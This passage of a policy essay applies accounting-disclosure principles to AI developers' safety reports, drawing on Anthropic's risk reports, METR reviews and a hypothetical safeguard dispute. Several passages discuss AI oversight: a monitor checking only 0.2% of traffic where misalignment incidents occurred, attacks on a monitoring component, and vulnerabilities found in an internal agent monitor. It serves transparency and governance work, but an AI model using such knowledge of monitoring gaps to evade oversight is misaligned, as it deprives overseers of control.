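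Companies can end up in disputes over when a report was due if their policies are vague about what triggers publication. The blog post *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* argues that Anthropic probably broke its Responsible Scaling Policy. Part of the argument depends on the meaning of "public release", which Anthropic had not defined. The company gave Mythos Preview to its launch partners first and to about 40 more organisations later, and the post argues that there is no principled reason to count only the second group. A framework could avoid this kind of dispute by defining the trigger as the first day on which anyone outside the company can use the model.

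Companies sometimes disclose small delays. In October 2024, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month interval ended, and explained that the extra time had improved the testing. It then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. The longer interval may well have produced better evaluations, but it also let the results get older before the company replaced them.

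### Periodic and event-driven reports

A periodic report appears on a schedule, while an event-driven report follows an event such as a release or an incident. Companies listed in the United States publish quarterly accounts and must also disclose certain major events within four business days.

Periodic reports are better for catching gradual change, such as a company giving its AI agents slightly more freedom each week. Event-driven reports are faster, but someone, usually the developer, has to decide that an event has occurred.

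Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) combines regular reports with analyses triggered by new models. The company promises a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its models as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. It also promises a separate analysis when it publicly deploys a model that it determines is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. For an internal model with significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research, the analysis is due within 30 days of the company determining that the model could pose such risks. Because the 30 days start only at that determination, a company could take two months to make it and still be on time.

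Without the separate analyses, if reports appear every six months and each covers the period up to 30 days before publication, an event on the day after one coverage date might not appear in a report for about seven months. Thezvi remarks that a month-old coverage date would have seemed fine a year ago but now seems like quite a while.

Anthropic's August 2026 report had a coverage date of 15 July and came out on 14 August. The incidents that led the company to raise its misalignment rating became known after 15 July. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog, the main cause of the increase was tests that the UK AI Security Institute ran between 25 and 28 July. If Anthropic had left out everything after the coverage date, readers might have seen the old rating of "very low".

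Anthropic's policy allows such late additions but does not guarantee that they will be complete. Accounting rules are stricter, since a company must disclose a material factory fire that happens after its financial year ends but before it approves its accounts. Safety reports need the same rule, because much can change in a month of AI development.

### How long outside review takes

The gap between a report and an outsider's opinion of it can be longer than the gap between an event and the report. METR lists the dates of its reviews of Anthropic:

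| Anthropic's report | Published | METR's review | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot sabotage report | 28 October 2025 | 28 October 2025 | 0 |
| Sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 February 2026 | 12 March 2026 | 30 |
| February Risk Report, automated research | February 2026 | 8 May 2026 | At least 69 |
| August Risk Report, misalignment | 14 August 2026 | 20 October 2026 | 67 |
| August Risk Report, automated research | 14 August 2026 | 5 November 2026 | 83 |

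The zero in the first row is misleading. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) came out at the same time as METR's review, but 69 days after Anthropic had finished the main draft on 20 August.

The last review appeared only nine days before Anthropic's next report could have been due at the earliest under its three-to-six-month schedule. METR had published its evaluation of a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, on 22 September, before either review of the August report appeared. Anyone deciding in September whether to trust Anthropic's account of its research speed had only that account to go on.

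In its formal process for external review, Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days of the reviewer receiving the report. The process is compulsory only in some cases, such as when a heavily redacted report covers models above the company's threshold for automated research. Illinois's audit law requires a developer to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

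Until a review appears, the developer could state on the report's first page that one is under way, which sections it covers and when to expect it. Readers could then decide whether to wait.

### Dated and visible corrections

Anthropic corrected its risk update on Mythos Preview three days after publishing it. A changelog at the front of the document, dated 10 April, lists the affected sections. One change clarifies that testers had attacked one key component of the monitoring system, not the full system. The changelog also records the addition of page numbers.

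Putting the list at the front and dating it are good practice. But the first change narrows a claim about a safeguard, and a busy reader could easily miss it beside a formatting change. In the changelog, Anthropic also describes the changes without quoting the old wording. A developer should list material corrections first, with the old text, the new text and any effect on the conclusions.

Corrections also need to reach people who have the original document. Anthropic used its August report to correct the February rating for biological risk, but someone who reads only the February report won't know about the correction unless the company marks it there too.

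When listed American companies conclude that investors should no longer rely on their published accounts because of an error, they generally have four business days to disclose this, even if the corrected figures are not ready. SB 53 has no equivalent rule for transparency reports. It lets developers amend their incident notices but does not require them to. A developer that found a serious gap could say at once which conclusions were in doubt and publish the new rating later.

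Old versions of a report should stay public, because other people's work refers to them. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers the 11 February version of Anthropic's report, and METR prepared a separate review of a version it received on 3 March. If Anthropic had overwritten the first version, readers could not have told whether a criticism was wrong or the company had since fixed the problem.

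### A 186-page report

Anthropic's February 2026 report was 104 pages long, according to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, and its August report was 186. At two minutes a page, the August report would take more than six hours to read.

Accountants would not consider a report hard to understand just because it is long. They expect readers to be careful and informed, and they do not let a company leave out a matter because it is complicated. Thezvi found almost all of the August report meaningfully new. The security blogger thought the descriptions of incidents were the useful part, and a strict page limit might have removed that sort of detail.

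The length still makes important disclosures easier to miss. The Next Web considered the eleven-month gap in the biological safeguards the most serious disclosure in the August report, but found that most press coverage led with the misalignment rating. The report disclosed the gap in Section 4. Journalists may have had other reasons for leading with the rating, but the public is unlikely to learn of a fact that professional readers pass over on publication day.

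The details of the gap are also hard to follow. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have flagged. Anthropic later searched the conversations with another model, which marked 1,197 as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from people deliberately testing the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic also wrote that discovering the gap made it more likely that there were similar problems it did not know about.

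Some of the wording requires knowledge that few readers have. Anthropic disclosed that many vendors' screening could not have stopped "even CB-1 threat actors". Readers must know what CB-1, the company's own label, means to understand how serious this is.

### What the summary must contain

The materiality test can also decide what belongs in a summary. If a fact would change the judgement of someone who had read only the summary, it belongs there. A summary of the safeguard gap might read:

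> From May 2025 to April 2026, our filters against biological weapons requests did not run on the platforms our contractors use. About 50,000 people had access. The same fault stopped us from recording warnings. We later searched the conversations and found no clearly concerning misuse. We missed this problem in our February report. We now rate the risk at that time as "low", not "very low", and we think other gaps like this are more likely than we did before.

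This takes less than a minute to read. It keeps the failure, its scale, the correction and the remaining doubt, but leaves out how Anthropic searched the conversations, which an expert can look up in the main text.

A summary should also mention any change in the meaning of a conclusion. Anthropic's threshold for novel biological weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" an attacker, but now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. The company reported that its models may give relevant attackers significant help but do not meet the new threshold. A summary that included only the finding that the models do not meet the new threshold would be true but badly misleading.

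Summaries can also replace numbers with reassuring words. Anthropic monitors its internal AI traffic, but the security blogger points out that the incidents behind the higher misalignment rating occurred in a category where the monitor checks only 0.2% of traffic. At that rate, if each check is independent, the monitor has about a 2% chance of seeing at least one of ten bad actions. A summary that cites monitoring as a reason for confidence should also say how much of the traffic is checked.

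Before publication, the developer can test its summary by asking a few knowledgeable outsiders to read it and write down how worried they are and why, then do the same after reading the full report. If their answers change, the summary probably needs the facts that changed them. Illinois's requirement for machine-readable risk summaries will help software compare reports, but it won't show whether people understand them.

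### Possible wording

This draft clause is an illustration, and no authority has approved it.

A developer publishes information early enough for readers to use it in the decisions it affects. The developer informs the responsible public authority before making extensive internal use of a model that poses materially more risk than those it has already reported on. It publishes a report on each model by the first day anyone outside the company can use the model, including in a trial. It also reports on the whole company at fixed intervals and includes every material event up to the day of publication. It tells the authorities and those affected about a serious incident within a fixed time of first having good reason to suspect one, and gives the dates when the incident began and when the developer found it. When the developer discovers a material error, it promptly states which conclusions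 readers should no longer rely on, marks the correction on the original report and keeps the earlier version public. It writes for reasonably knowledgeable readers who study the report carefully, and does not omit a matter because it is complex. The summary includes every fact that would change the judgement of someone who read nothing else, including failed safeguards, corrections to earlier reports and changes to thresholds.

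## Deciding between characteristics when they conflict

A developer cannot always satisfy every clause drafted so far. A full description of an attack may help someone repeat it, and an outside check takes time that readers may not have. When two characteristics conflict, someone must decide which one to prioritize.

IPSASB, which writes accounting standards for governments, leaves the choice between conflicting characteristics to professional judgement. It does not rank the characteristics in two tiers, and it lists the need to balance them as a separate constraint. This can work for accountants, who have similar training and whose work is audited. AI developers have no comparable profession, and each would have a stake in its own decisions, so a framework for safety reports needs a more definite method.

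### A procedure in five steps

A developer facing a conflict could work through these steps:

1. State the decision at stake, who will make it, when, and whether they can reverse it.
2. Name the characteristics in conflict.
3. Apply relevance and faithful representation first, and reject any option that would leave readers with an irrelevant or misleading account.
4. Choose the remaining option that loses least. For each one, compare what readers would do with what they would do if they knew everything, and give most weight to mistakes that are severe or hard to reverse.
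5. Disclose the choice, the reasons for it, what readers have lost, and when they can expect to get it.

The third step comes from accounting, and the fourth has a precedent there. FASB lets a board reduce one enhancing characteristic to gain more of another, and it prescribes no order for doing so. FASB also accepts that extra disclosure can partly make up for lost comparability.

In accounting, a standards board settles most conflicts between characteristics once, in a standard, and publishes its reasons. Until AI safety reporting has its own standards, developers will settle these conflicts themselves, so they should publish their reasons as a board would.

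The framework also departs from FASB's ranking of timeliness below relevance, which works less well when readers cannot undo a decision. IPSASB holds that information must be timely and understandable to be relevant, which is closer to what is needed here. In the third step, a developer should therefore reject an option that would inform readers only after they had made such a decision.

### Completeness against information hazards and trade secrets

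Some details that readers need could also help an attacker. Charnock and colleagues note that describing a company's internal monitoring, or how it stress-tests its classifiers, could expose weaknesses, though they think companies can manage most disclosure risks with existing practices. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda, warns that methods for drawing more dangerous capabilities out of a model could be sensitive to share, but readers need to know how hard testers tried to draw out those capabilities in order to interpret a low score.

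Publishing details may also improve safety, because one company's details could help another make its models safer. Cotra writes that AI companies learn about one another's work mainly from public documents, because sharing it privately with a competitor is socially and legally difficult. Researchers at these companies read each other's risk reports for practical help with training and monitoring, but usually find too little detail to copy what the other company did.

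People in computer security have long dealt with this conflict. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) recounts that researchers who looked for software flaws faced legal and reputational attacks, which eventually led to agreed procedures for disclosure. Researchers can now report a flaw through an intermediary, such as a government body. The paper recommends a similar written process for AI, where some companies' terms of service still discourage people from looking for flaws.

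A developer can often report a danger without explaining how to reproduce it. In October 2026, METR announced that one of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Step-by-step instructions for using such flaws would help an attacker until the company fixed them. But readers could safely learn how many there were, how much skill each took to exploit, what an attacker could have done with them and whether the company had fixed them.

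Similarly, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports that workshop participants suggested the structure of a risk model is often more useful to outsiders than its exact numbers, which may be more sensitive and apply less well elsewhere. A developer could publish the steps by which it thinks a disaster might happen and the safeguard that should interrupt each step, while giving the detailed scenarios only to trusted technical bodies.

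An account with gaps can still be faithful. IPSASB observes that a depiction is less faithful if it implies a level of completeness that nobody could achieve in practice. By the same reasoning, a report that identifies its gaps represents the risk better than one edited to look complete.

Trade secrets are a weaker reason to withhold information than information hazards, because publishing them mainly hurts the company. But the two are not always easy to separate. Anthropic redacted METR's assessment of the company's research speed on the grounds that the material could accelerate other developers. Publishing it would cost Anthropic money, and could also endanger the public if faster rivals took less care. Mowshowitz wanted fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting the assessment at all. Byrne, the chair of the parliamentary committee that asked for the full text, replied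 that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that companies put competition before public safety.

If a developer says it is withholding material only to avoid speeding up its rivals, one test is whether it will give a regulator the full text on secure terms. If it refuses, it should have to give a further reason, such as evidence that the regulator could not keep the text safe.

### A second constraint beside cost

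FASB applies one general constraint, cost, to everything a company might report. In 2008 it proposed materiality as a second constraint. Some respondents objected that materiality does not constrain companies, because they are free to report immaterial items. FASB now treats materiality as an aspect of relevance. It also considers requests for simple or practical rules as part of cost.

Cost is a sufficient limit on disclosure in financial reporting because publishing a company's accounts rarely endangers anyone. Investors bear the expense and get most of the benefit, and a standard-setting board can estimate the expense in advance for companies in general. The harm from an information hazard falls on outsiders who may never see the report. It also depends on what a particular paragraph reveals, which the developer usually understands better than anyone else.

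This gives the developer an opportunity for abuse. Charnock and colleagues point out that companies may be reluctant to disclose stress tests that show their safeguards to be inadequate. A failed safeguard is both embarrassing and useful to attackers, so an honest redaction and a self-serving one can look identical. A constraint for information hazards should therefore come with three conditions:

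- **A stated reason.** The developer identifies the harm that publication would make more likely, and roughly how. "Security reasons" is too vague for anyone to dispute.
- **A description of what is missing.** Readers learn its subject, its approximate length, and whether any conclusion depends on it.
- **A confidential reader.** Someone with the right expertise reads the full text and can say publicly whether the reason and the description are accurate.

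Suppose a developer removes four pages and explains that they describe ways to get past a filter, but three of them actually record how managers ignored warnings about the filter. The explanation sounds plausible, and only someone who had read the pages could tell the public that most of them were safe to print.

The confidential reader also needs a right of access. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported in September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing. Companies may have good reasons to decline particular requests, but the public cannot rely on a reviewer whom the developer can turn away.

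Hazards can be temporary, so each omission should have a review date. Once a developer has fixed a flaw and customers have installed the fix, it may be able to publish most of what it withheld.

### Timeliness against verification

In May 2026, METR reviewed the automated research section of Anthropic's February report. It agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. If Anthropic had waited for the review before publishing, readers would have gone more than two months without an account of models that people were already using. But anyone who relied on the report before the review was trusting an argument that was weaker than it appeared.

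One reason to wait is that people tend to keep relying on the first figure they see. Those who build a plan around it may never see the correction, or may find it too expensive to change the plan. But withholding a figure also affects decisions, because readers without it rely on guesses or the company's advertising.

Whether a developer should publish a claim before checking it depends partly on whether the claim is a warning or a reassurance. People who act on a mistaken warning take precautions they did not need and can usually stop, while people who rely on a mistaken reassurance may be exposed to a danger for months. A developer should therefore publish warnings at once and label them as unchecked, but should not use an unchecked reassurance to justify a step it cannot reverse. Readers who hear several false alarms may ignore the next warning, so the developer should also announce when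 a check shows that a warning was wrong.

### Comparability against relevance

A familiar test gives readers a series of results over time, and may be the only one that several companies use. But once every model gets nearly full marks, the test stops distinguishing between them. On a test of 100 questions, two models that each have a 95% chance of answering any question correctly will differ by two points or more about 60% of the time, so a two-point lead that a company advertises may be due to chance.

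FASB accepts a temporary loss of comparability when a new accounting method is adopted, and the same reasoning applies to replacing a worn-out test. Reporting old and new results side by side for one period limits the loss. The old test is still worth running, perhaps with its results in an appendix, because it takes little effort and would reveal a sudden drop, but no conclusion should be based on it.

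A developer could abuse this ruling by retiring a test just after it gives a bad result. Many safety tests exist to rule out a danger: if the model cannot do the task, the developer need not worry about anything harder. When models begin to succeed at the task, the test can no longer rule out the danger, and their success is itself a sign of greater risk. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the security blog's commentary, noted that the company's best task-based tests of automated research had reached their ceiling, and that it kept its rating of "low" with noticeably less conviction. Before retiring such a test, a developer should report that it can no longer rule out the danger. The safeguards that depended on the result should stay in force until a better test shows that the model does not need them.

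### Neutrality against caution

One argument for reporting a risk figure somewhat higher than the developer's best estimate is that understating a danger may contribute to many deaths, while overstating it usually delays a product. Accounting had much the same debate over prudence, and the international boards decided that companies should take equal care with good and bad news.

Padded estimates are a problem because readers have different things at stake. Suppose a hospital thinks that missing a real danger would be nine times as bad as reacting to a false one. If *p* is the chance that the danger is real, the hospital should act when 9*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, or when *p* is above 10%. A regulator who puts the ratio at 99 to 1 should act when *p* is above 1%.

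If the developer's best estimate is 6%, the regulator acts and the hospital does not, because each applies its own degree of caution. If the developer doubles the figure to 12% to be safe, the hospital also acts, although by its own standard it should not. Readers who suspect padding may start halving every figure, and will then underestimate the danger when a developer has reported honestly.

Padding a risk estimate also distorts the trend across years. If the true risk is 2% in both years and the developer reports 4% and then 2%, the risk appears to have halved. Accountants object to understated assets for the same reason.

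Delay can also cause harm. A model kept off the market might have helped doctors or found software flaws before criminals did. Someone who knows only the padded figure cannot weigh these losses properly.

A framework can keep estimates neutral and still allow for caution. The developer can set a low limit for the risk it will accept, and can require stronger evidence to state that a risk is below that limit than to raise a concern. The draft clause on verifiability already applies this stricter standard of evidence by preventing a developer from claiming that a risk is below a limit based on evidence that nobody else has seen.

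Requiring stronger evidence for good news than for bad departs from accounting, where the international boards reject any such general requirement. Investors can lose money from errors in either direction, so equal treatment is reasonable for them. But the people exposed to an AI model can lose far more from a false reassurance than from a false alarm. If the developer has no sound basis for estimating a risk, it should report the risk as unknown and treat the limit as not met.

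### Completeness against understandability

Every fact a developer adds to a report makes the others harder to find. At two minutes a page, someone with half an hour could read about 15 pages of Anthropic's 186-page August report, or 8% of it. She would probably miss any particular fact unless she found it through the summary or contents page. On this view, a developer could inform more people by cutting the report to 20 pages.

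The case against cutting details from a report is that the developer would choose what to cut, and accountants do not accept complexity as a reason for leaving something out. Experts also need details that most people would not understand, and those experts advise everyone else.

Completeness takes priority here under the procedure because it is part of faithful representation. But the developer could limit the summary to three pages instead of shortening the report. It would then have to rank its disclosures by how much each would change a reader's judgement, and the full report would still contain the evidence. Under such a limit, Anthropic would have had to decide how high to rank the gap in its biological safeguards.

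Some conflict remains if three pages cannot hold all the material facts. The developer should then lengthen the summary rather than merge several separate failures into a phrase such as "some safeguards did not perform as intended".

### The incentive not to look

A developer that must publish every danger it finds has a reason to search less thoroughly. Suppose a test costs $1 million and has a 10% chance of finding a serious flaw. Publishing the flaw would cost the developer $50 million in delays and lawsuits. If the developer skips the test and the flaw exists, the flaw has a 20% chance of causing an accident that would cost the developer $200 million.

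| Choice | Calculation | Expected cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Run the test and publish | $1m + 10% × $50m | $6m |
| Do not run the test | 10% × 20% × $200m | $4m |

A developer that counted only its own costs would not run the test, even if an accident would cost the public billions. Charnock and colleagues argue that developers ultimately benefit from finding problems, because they can fix them before an accident or a penalty. That is true whenever an accident would cost the developer enough to justify the test, but in this example it would not.

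Dropping the duty to publish would not remove the problem. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that without such duties, companies in safety-critical fields have an incentive to suppress records of danger. Companies have lost court cases because their own documents showed that they knew of a risk. If the law requires records and outsiders examine them, thin records reflect badly on the company, which gives it a reason to investigate properly.

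A framework could change either line of the table. Participants in the risk modelling workshop suggested safe harbours, which protect a company from some legal consequences of what it reports. If a safe harbour and a period of confidential reporting cut the cost of a discovery from $50 million to $10 million, the test would cost $2 million on average, and the developer would run it. A safe harbour should cover the act of reporting a flaw but not any harm the flaw later causes, because otherwise the developer might report the flaw and leave it unfixed.

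The other approach is to penalize developers for skipping required tests. With a guaranteed penalty of $5 million, skipping the test would cost $9 million in total, and testing would again be cheaper. This works only for dangers that someone has anticipated and put on the list of required tests. For other dangers, the developer can at least report those it hasn't tested for as unknown, so that it gets no credit for not testing.

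Competition gives developers another reason to stay silent. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that has found a hazard and must decide whether to warn the public. The warning lets others defend themselves, but it also suggests that the laboratory is ahead, which may prompt a rival to speed up. In the model, laboratories with the most valuable leads lose the most when a rival speeds up, so they stay silent more often.

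In this model, rewarding warnings can increase both the number a laboratory publishes and how often its rival speeds up in response. With one set of invented values, the laboratory publishes 12 of every 100 hazards it finds, and the rival speeds up after 3 of those warnings. If the reward for reporting doubles, the laboratory publishes twice as many warnings, 24, but the rival speeds up four times as often, after 12 of them. An observer who checked only whether the warnings were accurate, or how advanced the reporting laboratories were, would not detect this problem.

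Ding finds that a confidential channel alongside public warnings can sharply reduce how often a public warning prompts a rival to respond. He also finds that if a laboratory's only gain from warning is a lower chance of a shared accident, its voluntary warnings reduce that risk overall, even when rivals respond. Outside rewards for warning can overturn this result, so they need a limit.

The model helps explain the incentives, but it is not evidence of how often any of this happens. It was motivated by Anthropic's April 2026 warning about Mythos Preview, and Ding accepts that public records cannot establish whether that warning changed OpenAI's release plans. In the model, the laboratory already has its evidence, so the results concern hiding a danger and not the earlier choice of whether to search for one. The results still support giving urgent findings to a confidential reader first, with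 a date for publication, so that defenders can act before rivals learn much.

### A dispute over 21 days

Suppose a developer plans to release a model on 1 June. The developer's safety framework allows at most 3% of attacks to get past a safeguard against biological misuse. Its staff tried 1,000 attacks, and 10 (1%) succeeded. An outside assessor is running its own 1,000 attacks and will finish on 22 June. It will find that 40 (4%) succeed, but nobody knows this on 1 June.

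The release team wants to publish the 1% figure because it is a true result and customers need information to act on. The assessor wants the developer to wait until the check is complete before publishing any figure, because people will remember the first one. A third proposal is to publish the 1% with a range, a note that no outsider has checked it, and a promise to revise it on 22 June.

The usual 95% range for 10 successes in 1,000 is about 0.5% to 1.8%, which excludes both the limit and the true answer. This range allows for chance but not for an assessor with better attacks. If the assessor's rate in five earlier outside checks was between one and five times the developer's own, a range based on that record would be 1% to 5%, which includes the limit.

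If the release goes ahead on 1 June in each case, readers might act as follows:

| Reader | No figure until 22 June | 1%, unchecked and unlabelled | 1%, labelled, with a range of 1% to 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Asks for the data, with little to base questions on | Turns to other companies | Asks how the developer knows it is within its limit |
| Business customer | Delays, or buys on reputation | Buys, and adds no filter | Buys, and adds its own filter until 22 June |
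| Another developer | Keeps its own safeguard | Copies this one | Tests this one before copying it |
| Investor | Holds its shares | Buys more | Holds its shares until the check is complete |
| Journalist writing for exposed people | Has no result to report | Reports that the model meets its limit | Reports that it may not |

If they had known about the 4%, the regulator would have intervened, the customer would have added a filter or waited, the other developer would not have copied the safeguard, the investor would not have bought more, and the journalist would have reported that the model was over its limit. The regulator, the customer and the journalist would come closest to those choices with the labelled figure. The other developer and the investor would choose equally well with the labelled figure or no figure, and only the unlabelled 1% would mislead them, so the labelled figure is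 the best option overall.

Following the procedure leads to the same answer without knowing the result of the check. The decision is whether to use the model, or allow its use, during the next three weeks, and any misuse in that time cannot be undone. Timeliness conflicts with verifiability. Publishing the 1% without a label would not be a faithful representation, because the developer knows that its own figures have often been too low and that a check is under way. Publishing nothing would leave readers without a figure when they make that decision. Publishing the labelled figure means going three weeks without outside assurance, which the developer discloses.

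The developer should therefore publish the labelled figure on 1 June without claiming that the model is within its limit. If the safety framework permits release only when the rate is at or below 3%, the developer has not yet shown that it may release the model. It should either postpone the release until 22 June or publicly admit that it is releasing the model without meeting its own condition. Releasing the model on those terms could also break the state laws that require the developer to follow its framework.

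A label protects people much less than a delay does. Suppose the developer releases the model anyway and people make 10,000 attempts at misuse before 22 June. At a rate of 4%, 400 succeed, all of which postponing the release would have prevented. If half the attempts go through customers who added a filter because of the label, and the filter stops three-quarters of what gets past the safeguard, 250 still succeed.

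The ruling also leaves several problems open. A new developer has no record of earlier checks to base a range on, so it would have to borrow one from other companies or report the upper end as unknown. News reports may quote the 1% without the label. If the assessor misses its date, the developer should say so that day and give a new one, but a company could use repeated delays to keep an unchecked figure in circulation.

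The outside check is also uncertain. The 95% range for 40 successes in 1,000 is about 2.9% to 5.4%, so the true rate for the assessor's attacks could be just within the limit. Under the framework, reassurance requires stronger evidence than concern, so the developer should treat the limit as exceeded until further tests show otherwise.

### Possible wording

A clause on conflicts could read as follows. It is an illustration and does not come from any existing standard.

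When two qualities of a safety report conflict, the developer identifies the decision readers face and whether they can reverse it. It rejects any option that would make the report irrelevant to that decision or misleading about the risk. From the remaining options, it chooses the one under which readers' decisions would differ least from those they would make with full information, giving most weight to severe and irreversible harm. It discloses its choice and reasons, what information readers have lost, and when it expects to supply that information. The developer does not raise or lower an estimate to be cautious, but it requires stronger evidence to state that a risk is below a limit than to report a concern. It reports an untested risk as unknown. It may withhold a detail if publishing it would make serious harm materially more likely. It then states the specific reason, describes what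 is missing and whether any conclusion depends on it, and sets a date for reviewing the omission. It also gives the full text to an independent reader who has a right to see it and may say publicly whether the reason is sound. The developer never withholds a detail to avoid embarrassment, or withholds one from the responsible public authority to avoid commercial harm. If it publishes a figure before an outside check is complete, it labels the figure as unchecked, gives a range that reflects how far earlier checks changed its results, and states the date by which it will confirm or revise the figure. It does not use that figure to claim that it has met a limit.

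## Whether a framework would constrain the people who use it

Even with a clause on conflicts, a framework leaves a lot to judgement. A developer could decide to publish a flattering figure and only then look for a characteristic that supports the decision. Accounting boards can also justify decisions after making them. Charles Horngren, who served on the board that preceded the FASB, wrote that most people have "an incredible talent for processing new facts" in ways that leave their earlier conclusions intact (quoted in Fisher, Fisher and colleagues, 2006, *Impact of FASB Qualitative Characteristics on the Promulgation of Statements*).

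If the characteristics constrain a board, they should sometimes lead it to a decision its members did not already favour. Nobody can observe what the FASB would have decided without its framework, so researchers have looked for indirect evidence in the wording of standards, the votes and backgrounds of board members, and share prices.

### How often standards mention the characteristics

Fisher and colleagues searched about 120 standards that the FASB issued from May 1980, when it published the characteristics. They counted the words "relevance" and "reliability" and the terms that the FASB then listed under each, such as predictive value and verifiability. They divided each count by the number of paragraphs, because a longer standard tends to use any term more often.

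| FASB chair at the time | Standards | Relevance terms per 100 paragraphs | Reliability terms per 100 paragraphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donald Kirk | 57 | 2.2 | 3.0 |
| Dennis Beresford | 39 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| Edmund Jenkins | 15 | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| Robert Herz | 10 | 1.3 | 1.2 |

The statistical test Fisher and colleagues ran does not support their view that the last row shows the start of a shift towards relevance. If nothing had changed between the four periods, differences at least this large would appear about 28% of the time for relevance and 34% for reliability.

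The terms are rare throughout, so the board probably did not work through the characteristics in writing for every standard. But word counts don't reliably measure how much the characteristics influenced its decisions. The board might mention relevance once when it was the deciding reason, or ten times to defend a decision it made for other reasons. It might also apply the idea without using the word, by asking what investors need to know.

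### Members' backgrounds and votes

If the text of the framework were enough to settle disputes, it would matter little who sat on the board. Allen and Ramanna (2013) tested this in *Towards an Understanding of the Role of Standard Setters in Standard Setting*, using 149 draft standards from 1973 to 2007 and the careers of all 39 FASB members and 41 SEC commissioners of the period. They used 908 comment letters from the largest audit firms to judge whether each draft would raise or lower relevance and reliability.

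When more board members came from investment banking or investment management, the auditors tended to see the board's drafts as more relevant and less reliable, partly because these members were more likely to propose fair values. The result held when Allen and Ramanna left out each regulator in turn, so it did not depend on any one person. Auditors have their own reasons to prefer reliable figures, which lower their risk of being sued, so Allen and Ramanna also had two experienced research assistants assess the drafts without knowing the study's purpose.

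The framework was therefore loose enough for a member's career to affect the result. The study does not compare the board with one that had no framework, so the framework may still have limited this effect. The growth of the finance industry could also explain both the appointments and the standards.

Chakravarthy (2014), in *The Ideological Homogenization of the FASB*, compared periods, taking December 1985 as the date when the FASB completed the main part of its framework. He studied the choice between two views of profit, which the FASB had called the number one issue in the project. On the revenue-and-expense view, accountants match each year's sales with the costs of earning them. On the asset-and-liability view, profit is the change in what the company owns minus what it owes.

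Suppose a company spends 10 million on advertising that will bring in customers for two years. An accountant who starts from revenue and expense may want to charge 5 million to each year. One who starts from assets and liabilities would charge all 10 million to the first year unless the company still has an asset at the end of that year.

Most people who commented on the FASB's draft definitions thought the drafts favoured the asset-and-liability view only slightly. That view was also unpopular, and one audit firm cited a study in which respondents preferred the alternative by more than 11 to 1. Yet by 1998 a FASB publication stated that the definitions "left no doubt" that the board had endorsed the asset-and-liability view.

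To find out how this happened, Chakravarthy matched 762 votes on 152 standards to the positions of the organisations that sponsored the board, such as the professional body for auditors. Members appointed after 1985 voted less like these organisations and more like one another, especially on standards that favoured the asset-and-liability view. They also dissented significantly less, and when they did, they were more likely than earlier members to complain that a standard did not go far enough towards that view. In 149 votes on 22 later standards involving fair value, Chakravarthy found that all but one of the dissents called for even more of it.

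A shared guide is supposed to produce agreement, but much of the fall in dissent may have come from how the board's members were chosen. Ten people who had signed the sponsors' comment letters later joined the board, and those appointed after 1985 had already shown a stronger preference for asset-and-liability standards in their letters. Ten people are a small group, though, and Chakravarthy could not see how the board's parent foundation chose members. He also accepts other explanations, including the arrival of members from finance after 1993.

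His own theory is that early interpretations of a vague text became harder to reverse as later decisions built on them. If he is right, the framework did constrain the board, but to an interpretation that few people had seen in it at the start. The drafters of an AI framework should therefore settle their largest known disagreement in the text itself. That disagreement is probably over whether to judge danger by what a model can do without its safeguards or by the harm expected with them in place. If the text is ambiguous about this, the first few people to apply it will decide for everyone else.

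### What share prices can show

If the characteristics help the FASB write rules that investors value, a new rule might raise share prices. Khan and three colleagues tested for this effect in 2018, and Waymire and Basu (2022), in *The Social Value of FASB*, consider their study the best evidence so far on the combined effect of the board's standards. The study measures how far share prices moved, beyond what the wider market would explain, on dates connected with each of 138 standards from 1973 to 2009. For 104 of the standards, or 75%, the average reaction was not statistically significant. The average reaction across all the standards was a fall of 0.07%, which was also not significant.

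That is evidence against large average gains to shareholders, but it doesn't show that the standards had no effect. If half of all companies gain 1% from a rule and the other half lose 1%, the average is zero. The other 34 standards produced a significant reaction, while chance alone would produce only about seven such reactions if Khan and colleagues used the usual 5% threshold. Investors may also have adjusted gradually, because the FASB publicises its deliberations long before it passes a rule. Khan and colleagues also found that the standards reduced investors' uncertainty about the value of shares, which may be a benefit in itself.

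The study is even weaker evidence about the framework, because it measures the effect of standards, and the FASB might have written similar standards without any agreed concepts. Share prices would be a particularly poor test for AI safety reports, whose primary users are the people exposed to the risk. A good rule could lower a developer's share price by making it disclose a dangerous flaw.

### Ramanna's charge

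Karthik Ramanna, one of the two researchers who studied members' backgrounds, made a more serious accusation in a 2022 essay. In its subtitle, he accuses regulators of fabricating "conceptual narratives to diffuse criticism". As Waymire and Basu summarise it, he argues that the FASB played down reliability, and especially verifiability, in its 2010 framework because this made it easier to promote fair values. He expects the quality of accounts to suffer.

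Waymire and Basu agree, arguing that managers have reasons to overstate performance because their pay and promotion depend on it, and that a demand for figures others can check limits how far they can go. They acknowledge that they offer no new evidence on the effects of the board's standards, so their support is mainly an expert judgement. According to Waymire and Basu, Erb and Pelger's 2015 study of the removal of "reliability" alleges that FASB staff and some board members exploited confusion about the word to redefine it and justify more fair values.

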